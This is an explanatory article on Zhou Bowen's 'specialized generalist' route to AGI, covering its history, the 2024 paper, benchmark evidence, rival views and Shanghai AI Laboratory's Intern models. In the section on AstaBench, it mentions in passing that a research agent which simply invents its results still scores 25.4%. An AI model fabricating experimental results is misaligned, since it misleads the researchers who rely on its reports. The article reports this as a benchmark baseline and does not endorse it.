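# Zhou Bowen's "integration of generalist and specialist" path to AGI

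## What is the "integration of generalist and specialist", and where did it come from?

The integration of generalist and specialist (通专融合, *tongzhuan ronghe*) is a thesis about how to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. He thinks developers should take a model that already handles a wide range of tasks, raise it above most human experts in at least one field without losing its breadth, and then add more fields, rather than wait for a general model to improve slowly at everything. He expects this route to be faster and more useful because a system with expert skill can do valuable work early, and that work produces good data for the next round of improvement.

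### Champions and chatbots

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016. Both played better than nearly any human, but neither could do anything else. Deep Blue could not play Go or draft a letter. The same limit applies to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and to any other specialist model, meaning one built or trained for a single narrow field.

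ChatGPT has the opposite profile. It is built on a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. The model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a stretch of text. After training on an enormous body of text, it can translate, program, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject. In *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, the English paper on Zhou's thesis, Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024) rated the chatbots of mid-2024 as about level with an untrained person, or slightly ahead, on many kinds of task that need no physical action.

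Developers' confidence in general models rests largely on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), training data and computation grow. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published the best-known early set in 2020. The curves are smooth enough for a developer to forecast the error of a very large model from a few small ones. They also flatten, with each further cut of, say, a tenth in the error requiring the inputs to be multiplied by the same factor again. The forecasts are for error averaged over a great deal of text, so they don't establish whether a model can do a particular specialist task, such as reading a biopsy.

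Zhou's complaint is about that gap. Zheng 郑 (2024) reported his conference speech for the Chinese news site Huanqiu in *WAIC 2024| 专家:通专融合是通往通用人工智能的战略路径*. Zhou said that breadth had improved enormously since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Professional skill, he said, had improved slowly, while demand for energy and data had risen sharply. Zhang and colleagues add that the supply of usable web text may run out. Zhou does not oppose scaling, because his specialized generalist needs a language model that has already been scaled up as its backbone.

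### Zhou and the laboratory

Zhou spent most of his career in industry. According to Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, he worked at IBM from 2003 to 2017, where he rose from research scientist to director and became chief scientist of the Watson Group, the division for IBM's question-answering system. He then spent four years at the online retailer JD.com as president of its cloud and AI business and founding dean of its AI research institute. In December 2021 he founded the company Frontis.ai. He also holds a chair at Tsinghua. According to labindex's *Zhou Bowen (周伯文)*, he became director and chief scientist of Shanghai AI Laboratory on 1 April 2024, after the death of its founding director, Tang Xiao'ou. He gave the conference speech three months later.

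Zhou has a stake in the technical history he tells. In 2017 he and six co-authors, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, published a method of self-attention, in which a network works out which parts of a sentence matter for representing the whole. The Transformer relies on self-attention throughout. *Bowen Zhou*, a biography from his research group, TsinghuaC3I, says the method anticipated some of the Transformer's key ideas. *Foundational AI theory and core frontier technologies*, his annotated publication list from Tsinghua University, goes further and says the Transformer adopted the method's mechanisms. The milder wording is safer, since several groups were working on self-attention at the time.

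The laboratory is a research institute, not a company. *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* (Fan 范 and Jiang 江, 2026) describes it as part of China's national strategic research force, and some Chinese reporters call it Pujiang Laboratory. It builds the Intern (书生) family of models and releases many of them openly. Zhou told Fan and Jiang that committees of young researchers, nominated by colleagues in each field, decide on directions and resources. A separate centre funds ideas that most of the staff doubt. Zhou said that one doctoral student's proposal led to the student heading a larger team than some senior researchers have.

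### Narrow, broad, general

Zhou places his thesis in a three-stage history of AI. In the first stage, artificial narrow intelligence, a model learns from large amounts of hand-labeled data, and each new task needs a new model. Zhang and colleagues consider this work largely complete by 2016. They must mean that the method was complete, not every system built with it, because their examples of narrow AI include AlphaFold, whose main paper dates from 2021.

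The next stage, artificial broad intelligence, is defined by self-supervised learning. A model can predict the next word and check it against the text, so nobody has to label the data. One network handles a task from beginning to end, and the typical product changes from a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, to a generator of text or images. Zhang and colleagues put all present language models in this stage or somewhere between it and the next. They define the last stage, AGI, by its ability to learn autonomously, without human intervention. Zhou's thesis is about the move from the second stage to the third.

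The origin of this division is less clear than the press coverage suggests. Zheng credits Zhou with creating the concepts of narrow and broad AI, out of thinking that began in 2015 and 2016. The paper Zhou co-authored a week after the speech doesn't claim this, and it cites IBM for the three stages. The reference gives the company name, a title ("The path to broad ai") and the year 2016, but no individual author.

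In a 2019 interview for *Voices in AI*, David Cox of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab also traced the narrow, broad and general labels to IBM, specifically to its Global Technology Outlook, a yearly exercise in which the company tries to predict what is coming. Cox described it as a collective effort in which the research division played a large part. Zhou held a senior post in that division in 2016, so he may well have contributed, and Zheng's version may overstate a real contribution. But none of this evidence shows that Zhou devised the scheme alone, and "narrow AI" was an ordinary term well before 2015.

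Zhou's version differs from IBM's in substance. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab defined broad AI by what systems would do: combine several kinds of data, learn from less of it, and move between tasks and domains. Zhou and his co-authors define it by how systems are trained, which lets them say the stage has already arrived. The boundaries between the three stages depend largely on who defines them. IBM now draws the line differently again, classing even ChatGPT as narrow in its current guide to the types of AI, on the grounds that it only chats.

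### A speech, a paper and an article

Zhou gave two speeches on 4 July 2024 that are easy to confuse. In the conference's plenary session, he spoke about safety and presented the "AI-45° law", the idea that on a chart with capability on one axis and safety on the other, development should roughly follow the diagonal, departing from it only briefly. Gao 郜, Ye 叶 and colleagues (2024) reported that talk for the Xinmin Evening News in *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信*. Zhou discussed the integration of generalist and specialist in his other talk, at the forum on the frontiers of science. There he argued that the path to AGI has two dimensions, generality and expertise, and sketched a three-layer technical programme for following it.

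The paper appeared on 11 July, with Kaiyan Zhang and Biqing Qi as equal first authors and Zhou as the third. According to its note on contributions, Zhou first proposed the concept and the technical roadmap, Zhang led the discussion and wrote the first draft, and Zhang and Qi together refined the framework. The acknowledgements mention talks that Zhou had given on the subject "over the past few years", so the idea is older than July 2024, though the paper doesn't date any of the talks. The acknowledgements also thank, among others, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose distinction between fast and slow thinking gave the paper its other main theme. The section on risks invokes the AI-45° law from the safety speech.

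Later in 2024, Zhou published an article of his own, *Building AGI through Specialized Generalist AI* (Zhou, 2024), in Communications of CCF, the magazine of the China Computer Federation. According to Tsinghua's entry for the article, it introduced SAGE, the laboratory's name for its three-layer design. The link in that entry instead opens the July paper, which describes the three layers but calls them simply a conceptual framework. The July paper is the fullest statement of the thesis from 2024.

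### One idea, several names

The Chinese phrase 通专融合 combines 通 (general or all-round), 专 (specialised) and 融合 (fusion), and it names an activity. The English paper uses "specialized generalist artificial intelligence", SGAI or SGI for short, for what this activity would produce, which is an AI that beats about 90% of human experts in at least one field and keeps its general abilities. The laboratory has also written "specializable generalist", which describes an AI that is ready to acquire expert skill rather than one that already has it. SGI can also stand for "scientific general intelligence", which is a different concept.

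The expansion of the acronym SAGE has changed. Tsinghua's entry for the 2024 article gives it as "Synergistic AGI Architecture for Generalized Expertise". By 2026 it had become "Synergistic Architecture for Generalizable Experts", the form used in *Intern S1 Pro Scientific Multimodal Foundation Model at Trillion Scale*, a summary of the paper on one of the laboratory's scientific models. The three layers are still there, so only the name seems to have changed. Shanghai AI Laboratory also has an unrelated science test for language models called *SAGE*, which covers 57 sub-fields from abstract algebra to geodesy.

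The meaning of the Chinese phrase has broadened too. In *Towards AI4S 2.0*, the February 2026 announcement of the Intern-S1-Pro model, it appears as the "integration of general and specialized capabilities", which is close to the original sense. In July 2026, however, Zhou used it with Fan and Jiang for a more commercial idea, in which firms combine a general model with their own private capabilities. A company could do this without holding any view about AGI. Zhou compared the model to water and the firm to a boat, which rises with the water and stays under its owner's control.

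### Why science

The laboratory also proposed "AGI for Science" in 2024. The usual phrase, "AI for Science", presents AI as a tool for scientists. In Zhou 周 (2026), *周伯文：“AGI4S六问”之再思考，人工智能与科学发现，双轮驱动新范式变革*, the text of a September 2026 speech, he explains that the new phrase was meant to name a partnership in which AI and science improve each other, and that AI need not have reached AGI first. Jiang 江 (2026), *周伯文：科学研究是下一个编程*, gives the same date and purpose, but it is a report of the same speech. Both accounts were given later, but the July 2024 paper itself gave scientific discovery only one paragraph, near the end, as one application among others.

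That paragraph contains the first reason for choosing science. Researchers face more literature than anyone can read and keep to their own specialities, and some evidence suggests that new papers depart from earlier work less often than they used to. A program built for one narrow task cannot solve this problem. A language model covers all the disciplines but lacks depth in any one of them. On this argument, breadth and expertise are each useless in science without the other. In the speech a week earlier, Zhou had also said that a language model's variability, a nuisance elsewhere, helps in suggesting hypotheses. He said his team's model had proposed some in biomedicine that later publications confirmed, but Zheng's report does not say how many proposals failed, so the successes are hard to judge.

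As a second reason, Zhou told Huang 黄 (2026), in *WAIC大咖说*, that protein folding suited a specialist model like AlphaFold because it combined a vast space of possibilities with a clear objective and plenty of training data. Few scientific problems have all three, which he thinks is why no second AlphaFold has followed. He calls AlphaFold a revolution in tools, but he wants a "revolutionary tool", such as a hypothetical AI in 1905 that learns special relativity and Riemann's geometry and works out general relativity for itself.

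By 2026 Zhou had reversed the relation between general AI and science. Xie 谢 (2026), in *周伯文WAIC主旨演讲*, reports him saying that science is the way past general AI's present limits, rather than an application of it. As evidence, he compared scientific research with programming. By his figures, the success rate of AI coding had risen from under 5% to over 88% in about eighteen months, while the best models had stayed near 3% on an Allen Institute benchmark of end-to-end research. He attributed the difference to feedback, because code runs or fails within seconds, whereas an experiment can take months and usually fails. A model that learned to work under such conditions would have to reason over long stretches and learn from its own mistakes.

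If AI mastered programming because feedback was quick, then the lack of quick feedback in science makes it hard to train AI on scientific problems as well as hard for AI to solve them. Zhou recognises this, and the laboratory's answer is to connect its models to simulations and automated laboratories so that results come back sooner. In his September speech, he gave an example more encouraging than the gloomy figures. He said that ten thousand AI agents had worked for 88 hours and produced a proof of existence and smoothness for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. He stressed that people had defined the problem and done the preparatory work. Mathematics is also the science most like programming in its feedback, because a proof can be checked line by line without an experiment.

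## What exactly does the thesis claim, and do its arguments hold?

Zhang and colleagues present the thesis as a chart with two axes. One measures generality, from narrow through broad to general AI. The other measures skill relative to people, using the scale from *Levels of AGI*, a 2024 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. A system is "emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person, "competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" if it beats everyone. Skilled adults are those who already have the skill in question, so a system that reads heart scans would have to match the top tenth of people who read them to count as "expert".

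AlphaFold has superhuman skill in a narrow domain. ChatGPT, as it was in mid-2024, was far more general but at the lowest skill level. Zhang and colleagues add a "broad" column between the narrow and general columns of Morris's grid and place the specialized generalist there. One of their examples is Med-Gemini, Google's medical version of its Gemini model, which has a general model's command of language and comes close to expert level in medicine. Their grid lists it as a specialized generalist, but they write that such systems are only approaching that level and need fuller testing.

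The "tipping point" on the map is the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Zhang and colleagues call the area above it the high-value area. A broad system below it is in an "intermediate state" and struggles to produce much of value. Zhou's route starts from ChatGPT's position on the map and reaches the 90th percentile in one field first.

### One field, a fifth of tasks, nearly all

| Stage | Expert skill | General ability |
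|---|---|---|
| Emerging SGI | One field, at the 90th percentile | An unskilled person's, or slightly better |
| Competent SGI | About 20% of common tasks | The median skilled adult's |
| Expert SGI | About 90% of tasks | Between the 50th and 90th percentiles |
| Expert AGI | A wide range of non-physical tasks | No longer separate from expert skill |

The 20% comes from the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that a fifth of causes often produce four-fifths of effects. Zhang and colleagues infer that mastering a fifth of skills would cover nearly 80% of ordinary situations. Nobody has measured whether work divides this way. They also give the number of stages as three in one place and five in another, but list four.

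A more important problem is that the definition is inconsistent. In different places, a specialized generalist must surpass "human experts", surpass 90% of them, or reach the 90th percentile of skilled adults. It must do so in a "task" or in a "domain", which are very different standards. The same grid classes Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker, as expert-level narrow AI. ChatGPT could already correct spelling and grammar about as well in 2024, so if one task is enough, it was a specialized generalist before the paper appeared. The thesis needs the stricter reading, in which a system outperforms about 90% of experts across a whole field, such as oncology.

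### From the map to a shortcut

Zhang and colleagues thought that most uses of language models in 2024 were still experimental and that narrow systems were too limited to make up for this, so they concluded that the valuable applications must lie where breadth and skill are both high. That is plausible for medicine or research, where most problems involve more than one speciality. It is too strong as a general rule, because AlphaFold has no breadth and its main developers won a Nobel Prize for it.

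They then argue that scaling has raised generality fast and skill extremely slowly. But their own figures put models near expert level on two tests. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 88.7 on a broad test of school and undergraduate questions, against 89.7 for experts in each subject. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67.2 on graduate-level science questions, against 65 for people with doctorates in the field. Zhang and colleagues respond that such scores overstate the models' ability, because the models still made common-sense mistakes and had trouble when a familiar task changed slightly.

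Their argument about variety is odder. Discovery needs many different guesses, since most will be wrong. Tuning a model to follow instructions and please its users makes its answers more alike, and asking it the same question many times and taking the most common answer helps less than before. Zhang and colleagues conclude that specialists need generality to stay inventive. But the evidence comes mostly from tuned chatbots, which are generalists, and heavy training on a single field could narrow a model in the same way. The evidence is therefore a good warning about how to specialise a model, but gives little reason to do so.

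The remaining step is the feedback loop from expert work to better data. This is believable within one field, but it speeds up progress toward AGI only if the gains carry over to other fields, and the evidence from people is discouraging. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, collects studies in which surgeons' skill at one operation fails to transfer to closely related ones, and neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart cases. Kilov thinks general intelligence may be no more than an "archipelago of experts", which would suit a plan of adding fields one by one. But if skills don't transfer between fields, the tenth field takes about as much work as the first, and the loop never accelerates. Language models may transfer skill better than surgeons do, but the argument holds only if they do.

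From these premises, Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for the same resources, specialized generalists lead to AGI faster and at lower cost than scaling. Their perspective paper offers no experiment or cost comparison, and they acknowledge that researchers still had to validate the effectiveness of specialized generalists.

### General models climb

The claim about slow progress in skill was soon out of date. In September 2024, two months after the paper, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model. Such a model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and developers train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards working that leads to a correct result. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI (2025) tested a series of models on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. GPT-4o ranked at the 11th percentile of human competitors, o1-preview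 at the 62nd, the full o1 at the 89th and an early version of o3 at the 99.8th. People who enter these contests are skilled programmers, so these percentiles are close to the map's own measure of skill, and by February 2025 general models had nearly reached the top of that axis.

OpenAI also compared a general model with a specialised one. It trained o1 further on programming to create o1-ioi, which it entered in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students with a maximum score of 600. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped them by behaviour and used a hand-built scoring procedure to choose up to 50 to submit. It scored 213. The general model o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems with the same submission limit, enough for a gold medal. It did this without a hand-built selection procedure, having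 learned on its own to write a slow but reliable program and use it to check its faster one.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of specialising, because OpenAI trained o3 with more reinforcement learning, and the version tested on the olympiad problems also had more recent training data. Within the same generation, specialising clearly helped. Extra training on code raised o1's Codeforces rating from 1673 to 1807, and the selection procedures raised it to 2214. Then o3, a general model from the next generation, surpassed it with 2724.

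OpenAI dropped contest-specific training after that. According to the technology news site The Decoder, its system for the 2025 programming olympiad combined general-purpose reasoning models and finished behind only five of 330 human contestants. The strongest of those models had just earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI used it for programming without modification. This is some evidence that skills transfer between fields, as the feedback loop requires. In 2026 an OpenAI system beat every human at AtCoder, another leading contest. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has stressed throughout these contests that it did not train its systems specifically for them.

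Nvidia then published results that favoured specialisation again. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes training the company's general Nemotron models on worked solutions to contest problems. The larger specialised system scored 535.4 on the 2026 IOI problems, under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, while the best human scored 498.27. The smaller model is more relevant to Zhou's argument about cost. It uses 3 billion parameters at a time, and after specialising it scored 48.5% on the 2025 problems in single attempts, compared with 45.5% for Nvidia's unspecialised large model, which uses 55 billion.

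Even so, the specialist depended on generalists. A general model from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote the solutions that both Nvidia models learned from, and it scored 55.3% in single attempts, beating both. Another Chinese general model, GLM-5.2, reached 66.0%. Ficek and colleagues tested their models only on three sets of contest problems, so their results don't show whether the models kept their broader abilities, as a specialized generalist must.

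The mathematical results of 2026 count more heavily against the idea that general models gain skill slowly. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof while working with Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) identifies Claude as a large language model. It is a general one, though here it worked with an expert mathematician and a specialist tool checked the proof. OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations is harder to classify, because it is less clear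 whether the company had trained the underlying model specially for mathematics.

So the premise was roughly right about the scaling of 2024, which had left GPT-4o near the bottom of the Codeforces rankings, but wrong as a forecast for general models. Zhang and colleagues deserve some credit because they had recommended giving models more computation to search for an answer, as part of the design for slow thinking, and reasoning models developed in roughly that direction.

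### Coding at 88%, research at 3%

Zhou answered in July 2026 by contrasting coding, by then above 88%, with end-to-end research, still near 3%. If general models excel only where a computer can quickly check the result, expertise in most fields still needs a different approach. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, likewise find real depth of reasoning only in areas such as mathematics and coding, which already have rigorous concepts.

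Neither Huang nor Xie names the test behind the coding figures, which Huang presents as the share of AI-written code that is usable. Xie calls the research benchmark "N2N" and attributes it to the Allen Institute. This is almost certainly E2E-Bench, an end-to-end test that the Allen Institute for AI published in October 2025 in *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025). The institute, the type of task and the 3% all match.

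In the harder version, an AI agent receives a research idea and must design an experiment, write and run the code, analyse the results and report them. A language model then marks the work against a checklist. The 3% is the share of tasks in which an agent satisfied every item, so one missed item fails the whole task. Bragg and colleagues calculate that an agent that gets 70% of steps right would complete about 3% of ten-step tasks (0.7¹⁰). There were 40 test tasks, so the best agents completed one.

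All 40 tasks are computing experiments, which don't require growing cell cultures or waiting months for results. The slow feedback that Zhou blames for AI's weakness in science therefore can't explain much of this score.

The score has also changed. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from Zhejiang University that satisfied 81.6% of checklist items on average and completed four of the 40 tasks (10%). The system topped the leaderboard of 4 September 2026, seven weeks after Zhou's speech. Claude Opus 4.7, running in a fairly generic agent program, came second with 65.5% of items. Even an agent that simply invents its results gets 25.4%.

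Tasks average about 12.7 items. If the items were independent, an agent that got 81.6% of them right would complete about 8% of tasks without a fault, close to the 10% that Li and colleagues found. To complete 88% of tasks, it would need to get about 99% of items right. Much of the gap between coding and research may therefore reflect the length of the tasks and the requirement that every item be right. Some faults also had little to do with science. In one task, the system lost six items because two old language models that the experiment required were unavailable.

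Zhou has better evidence than the 3%. He told Huang that most of the best models scored no more than 50 on a test that the laboratory built with 100 scientists from ten fields. On another test, NatureBench, no model could reproduce a *Nature*-level result, even with all the references and data. Jiang reports that in September, after praising the Navier–Stokes proof, Zhou still maintained that AI had not produced a change of scientific paradigm. His contrast holds up as a description of where AI is strong, but it is much weaker as evidence that research ability has stalled.

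### If every leading model qualifies

By early 2025, o3 outperformed 99.8% of competitive programmers and could also translate a letter or explain a tax form. It and every leading model since fit the definition of an emerging specialized generalist. Even Medprompt, one of the original examples that Zhang and colleagues list beside Med-Gemini, is a set of prompting techniques that Microsoft researchers applied to GPT-4, a general model, without extra medical training. If developers who never adopted Zhou's plan keep producing what it describes, the description can't be what makes the thesis distinctive, and the thesis has to be judged as a claim about method.

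In its modest form, the method is to train a model broadly and then concentrate on improving it in chosen fields. Most developers now do something like this, since reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers, and mathematics and code provide many of them. Zhou could fairly call this an integration of generalist and specialist, but the thesis would then describe common practice and give no reason to prefer his laboratory's route to anyone else's.

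The ambitious form of the thesis is that concentrating on expert fields first gets a developer to AGI sooner and more cheaply than improving a model across the board. So far, specialised and general systems have repeatedly overtaken each other. Specialising o1 helped until o3 arrived, and then Nvidia's specialist model, built on a newer base, retook the lead. Research agents show a similar pattern. The Allen Institute's purpose-built Asta Panda, running on a 2025 Claude model, scored 56.5% on the hard benchmark and fell behind the generic program with Opus 4.7. Zhejiang's research system, which uses a general DeepSeek model, then overtook both. Specialising seems to give a lead in the chosen field for about one generation of models, but none of these cases shows that it brings general intelligence closer.

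### Proteins and laundry

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, make a bolder case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They want the field to give up AGI as a goal. They argue that people seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player, yet an ordinary computer can beat him. The researchers propose aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outperform people at any task they do and can also learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure progress by how fast it learns a new skill.

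Zhou wants a single system that stays broad as it gains expertise in more fields. Goldfeder and colleagues would build the strongest specialists they can and connect them when a job needs several, because they think one AI shouldn't handle tasks as different as protein folding and laundry. Belova and colleagues propose a similar design because of energy costs, with small expert models and a light general model that passes questions between them. LeCun's group also doubts that next-word prediction models are the right foundation, whereas Zhou builds on them.

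Their main theoretical support is the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats all others when performance is averaged over every possible problem, so a method does better only by suiting the problems it is used on. They add that tasks can compete for capacity within one network, so that training on one worsens performance on another, and they cite AlphaFold as their example of what specialization achieves.

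The theorem is too weak to support the argument Goldfeder and colleagues build on it. Its average includes problems with no pattern, whereas the tasks people care about share language, logic and arithmetic, so practice at one can help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that this happens when tasks have a common structure, and OpenAI's success in both mathematics and programming seems to be an example. They also accept that a general system might match a specialist if it specialises internally, for instance by sending different inputs to different parts of the network. Many large models now do this, including both of Nvidia's, so almost any successful general model could count as evidence for specialisation, which makes the claim hard to test. Zhou's definition has the same weakness.

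The main disagreement between LeCun's group and Zhou is over AlphaFold, which the group treats as the archetype of a specialist system and Zhou considers a rarity. If Zhou is right, separate specialists will soon run short of suitable problems, which is a better argument for keeping AI systems broad than any in the 2024 paper.

### Easier to control?

Zhang and colleagues also claim that specialized generalists are more controllable than generalists because their boundaries are clearer. They don't test this, and it is hard to reconcile with their own definition. Narrow AI has clear boundaries because, for example, a chess program can't give medical advice. A specialized generalist keeps a general model's abilities, so it can go wrong in the same ways, and it adds expert skill in a field where errors or misuse may do more harm. Zhang and colleagues also expect such systems to identify new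 tasks for themselves, which would blur the boundaries further. An operator could still confine one to a single field, but could do the same with any general model.

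## How would such a system be built, and what have the laboratory's models shown?

The design in the July 2024 paper has three layers. Developers first improve two kinds of thinking, then get them to share work, and finally let the whole system learn from its results. The two kinds are Kahneman's System 1, the fast thinking used to recognise a face, and System 2, the slow thinking used to work through a long sum. Zhang and colleagues apply the labels loosely. They call a language model System 1 if it answers at once and System 2 if it reasons step by step, but they also use the labels for small and large models.

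### Fast and slow models

To improve System 2, Zhang and colleagues recommend search, in which the model generates several possible next steps, a scoring procedure estimates which are promising, and the model continues from those. AlphaGo chose its moves in a similar way. Most work on search with language models had been on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and they acknowledge that using search for open-ended writing was largely unexplored.

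System 1 then improves by distillation. The slow system works through many problems, and developers use its best answers to train a smaller model to produce such answers directly. Zhang and colleagues compare this to how long practice turns an expert's explicit rules into intuition.

In the second layer, fusion, the two systems divide the work. A router can send each question to the model that suits it. In a cascade, the small model tries every question and passes those it answers with low confidence to the large model. If the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one and passes on a fifth of the questions, the average cost is 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3 of the large model's. The saving is worthwhile only if the small model's confidence is a reliable guide to when it is likely to be wrong. SwiftSage, a 2023 system that Zhang and colleagues cite, uses a small model for the simple steps of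 a single task and GPT-4 for the hard ones.

The third layer is self-improvement. The system attempts unfamiliar tasks, checks whether it succeeded using simulations, software tools and the physical world, and learns from the outcome. New training can overwrite old skills, a problem called "catastrophic forgetting". Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping one system stable while updating the other, and storing knowledge in separate modules.

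### One model, trained on everything

SAGE shortens the names of the layers to Foundation, Fusion and Evolution, and changes what fusion means in practice. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a single large model trained jointly on general and scientific tasks, not a fast model and a slow one passing work between them. The model still has a quick mode and a "thinking" mode, but in the published tests its developers chose the mode for each benchmark.

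*Intern-S1* (Intern-S1 team, 2025) describes a model built from an existing generalist model, Qwen3-235B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team added components for images and for measurements over time, such as earthquake recordings. They trained it on a further 5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), over half of them scientific. Filtering raised the share of web text from the fields they wanted from about 2% to over 50%. The team then trained the model on more than 1,000 kinds of task by reinforcement learning.

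Intern-S1 detects which notation its input uses and represents the same letter differently in each. The letter C, for example, can stand for carbon in a molecule, a base in DNA or an option in a multiple-choice question. An ordinary language model gives all three the same starting representation, which tends to reflect mainly the most common use.

Intern-S1-Pro, from March 2026, has one trillion parameters, four times as many as Intern-S1, but uses only 22 billion for each token. It is a "mixture of experts", a network with many interchangeable parts, called experts, and a router that activates a few of them at a time. The experts are not assigned to subjects such as chemistry or biology. The team built the model by increasing the number of experts in Intern-S1 and training the result on another 6 trillion tokens.

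Mixing the two kinds of data can make a model worse at both, because a table of chemical properties looks nothing like a news story. The team took three measures against this:

- They rewrote structured records as sentences, and turned lists and matrices of numbers into descriptions of what the numbers mean.
- They varied the material, with dozens of phrasings for the same instruction. Where the original answer was a bare number or label, a strong model wrote out reasoning that led to it.
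- They put one kind of hidden instruction before scientific examples and a different kind before general ones, so that the model could tell which sort of task it faced.

The last measure keeps the two kinds of knowledge partly separate, although the model is meant to fuse them. The team reports that the measures work together but does not report how much each contributes.

### Twenty-one tasks in biology

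The team's main evidence for joint training is a comparison with a specialist model. He, Ren and colleagues (2024), many of them also at Shanghai AI Laboratory, published *Biology-Instructions*, a set of 21 tasks with over three million training examples. In each task, the model receives one or more DNA, RNA or protein sequences and predicts a property, such as how brightly a protein glows. They also released ChatMultiOmics, a specialist made by training Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on this data.

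Intern-S1-Pro, the larger model, averaged 52.45 on the tasks, while the specialist averaged 39.24. Intern-S1-Pro scored higher on 17 tasks and lower on four. It trailed furthest in sorting RNA molecules into families, where it scored 34.50 and the specialist scored 63.09.

Two tasks account for 46% of the total gain. The model scored 78.14 on protein fluorescence, against the specialist's 2.57, and 72.70 on enzyme function, against 19.79. Without these two tasks, its average lead falls from 13.2 points to 7.8. The score of 2.57 suggests that the specialist had barely learned the fluorescence task, so beating it there is not much of an achievement.

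The Intern-S1-Pro team credit their model's larger size and stronger general reasoning. They say both models learned from the same underlying dataset, but that they reworded Intern-S1-Pro's copy into more fluent text. The training methods differed too. For the smaller model, He and colleagues used LoRA, a technique that needs less computation because it trains small additions to a model instead of adjusting all its parameters. It gave nearly random results until they trained the model on raw biological sequences first.

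So the comparison changes the size, wording, training method and amount of general data at once. To isolate the benefit of joint training, the team would need to train the same trillion-parameter model on biology alone and see whether it did worse.

ChatMultiOmics is also an unusual example of a specialist, because it is a general chatbot with extra training in biology. That makes it closer to Zhou's own approach than to AlphaFold. Narrower programs can be harder to beat. *SciReasoner* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), another project from the laboratory, trained a language model on 40 million scientific examples. The model achieved the best known result on 54 of 103 tasks, but dedicated models that don't process language did better on several classification tasks.

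### A lead that depends on the test

Intern-S1-Pro's scores on nine scientific tests look impressive beside those of the leading general models of early 2026.

| Test | Subject | Intern-S1-Pro | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciReasoner | Mixed sciences | 55.5 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Biology-Instructions | DNA, RNA and proteins | 52.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| SmolInstruct | Small molecules | 74.8 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
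| Mol-Instructions | Molecules and proteins | 48.8 | 12.3 | 34.6 |
| MatBench | Properties of materials | 72.8 | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| XLRS-Bench | Satellite and aerial images | 52.8 | 50.4 | 51.8 |
| MSEarth-MCQ | Earth-science figures | 65.2 | 62.6 | 65.8 |
| MicroVQA | Microscope images | 63.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 |
| SFE | Mixed scientific images | 52.7 | 47.5 | 58.9 |

On the 12 general tests, the model trails Gemini on seven and GPT-5.2 on five. It scores below both models in competition mathematics and programming, but above both on some tests of locating objects in images and using tools to answer questions.

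Intern-S1-Pro leads Gemini by an average of 24 points on the first five scientific tests in the table, which come with large sets of training examples. It trails by about three points on the other four. The team confirms that it trained on the biology set. If it also trained on the other sets, much of the lead comes from training on the same kinds of question. The other four tests all involve images, so weaker image understanding could also partly explain the pattern.

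How much the practice helps can be estimated in biology. ChatMultiOmics, which has 8 billion parameters, outscores Gemini 3 Pro by 27 points, two-thirds of Intern-S1-Pro's lead over Gemini 3 Pro. A developer could therefore get most of the advantage by training a small model on the published examples.

Such training can teach real skill or merely the expected form of an answer. When He and colleagues tested general models, they explained each task and specified the answer format, yet GPT-4o still did little better than chance, so it evidently lacked more than familiarity with the format. They also gave ChatMultiOmics 1,000 examples of each of four unfamiliar protein tasks. On one, describing the reactions an enzyme speeds up, it scored 0.60, against 0.52 for a model trained on the full set of about 54,000 examples, and it came fairly close on the other three. These results may reflect transfer,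 but the score measures how far an answer's wording overlaps with the reference, which rewards learning the expected wording.

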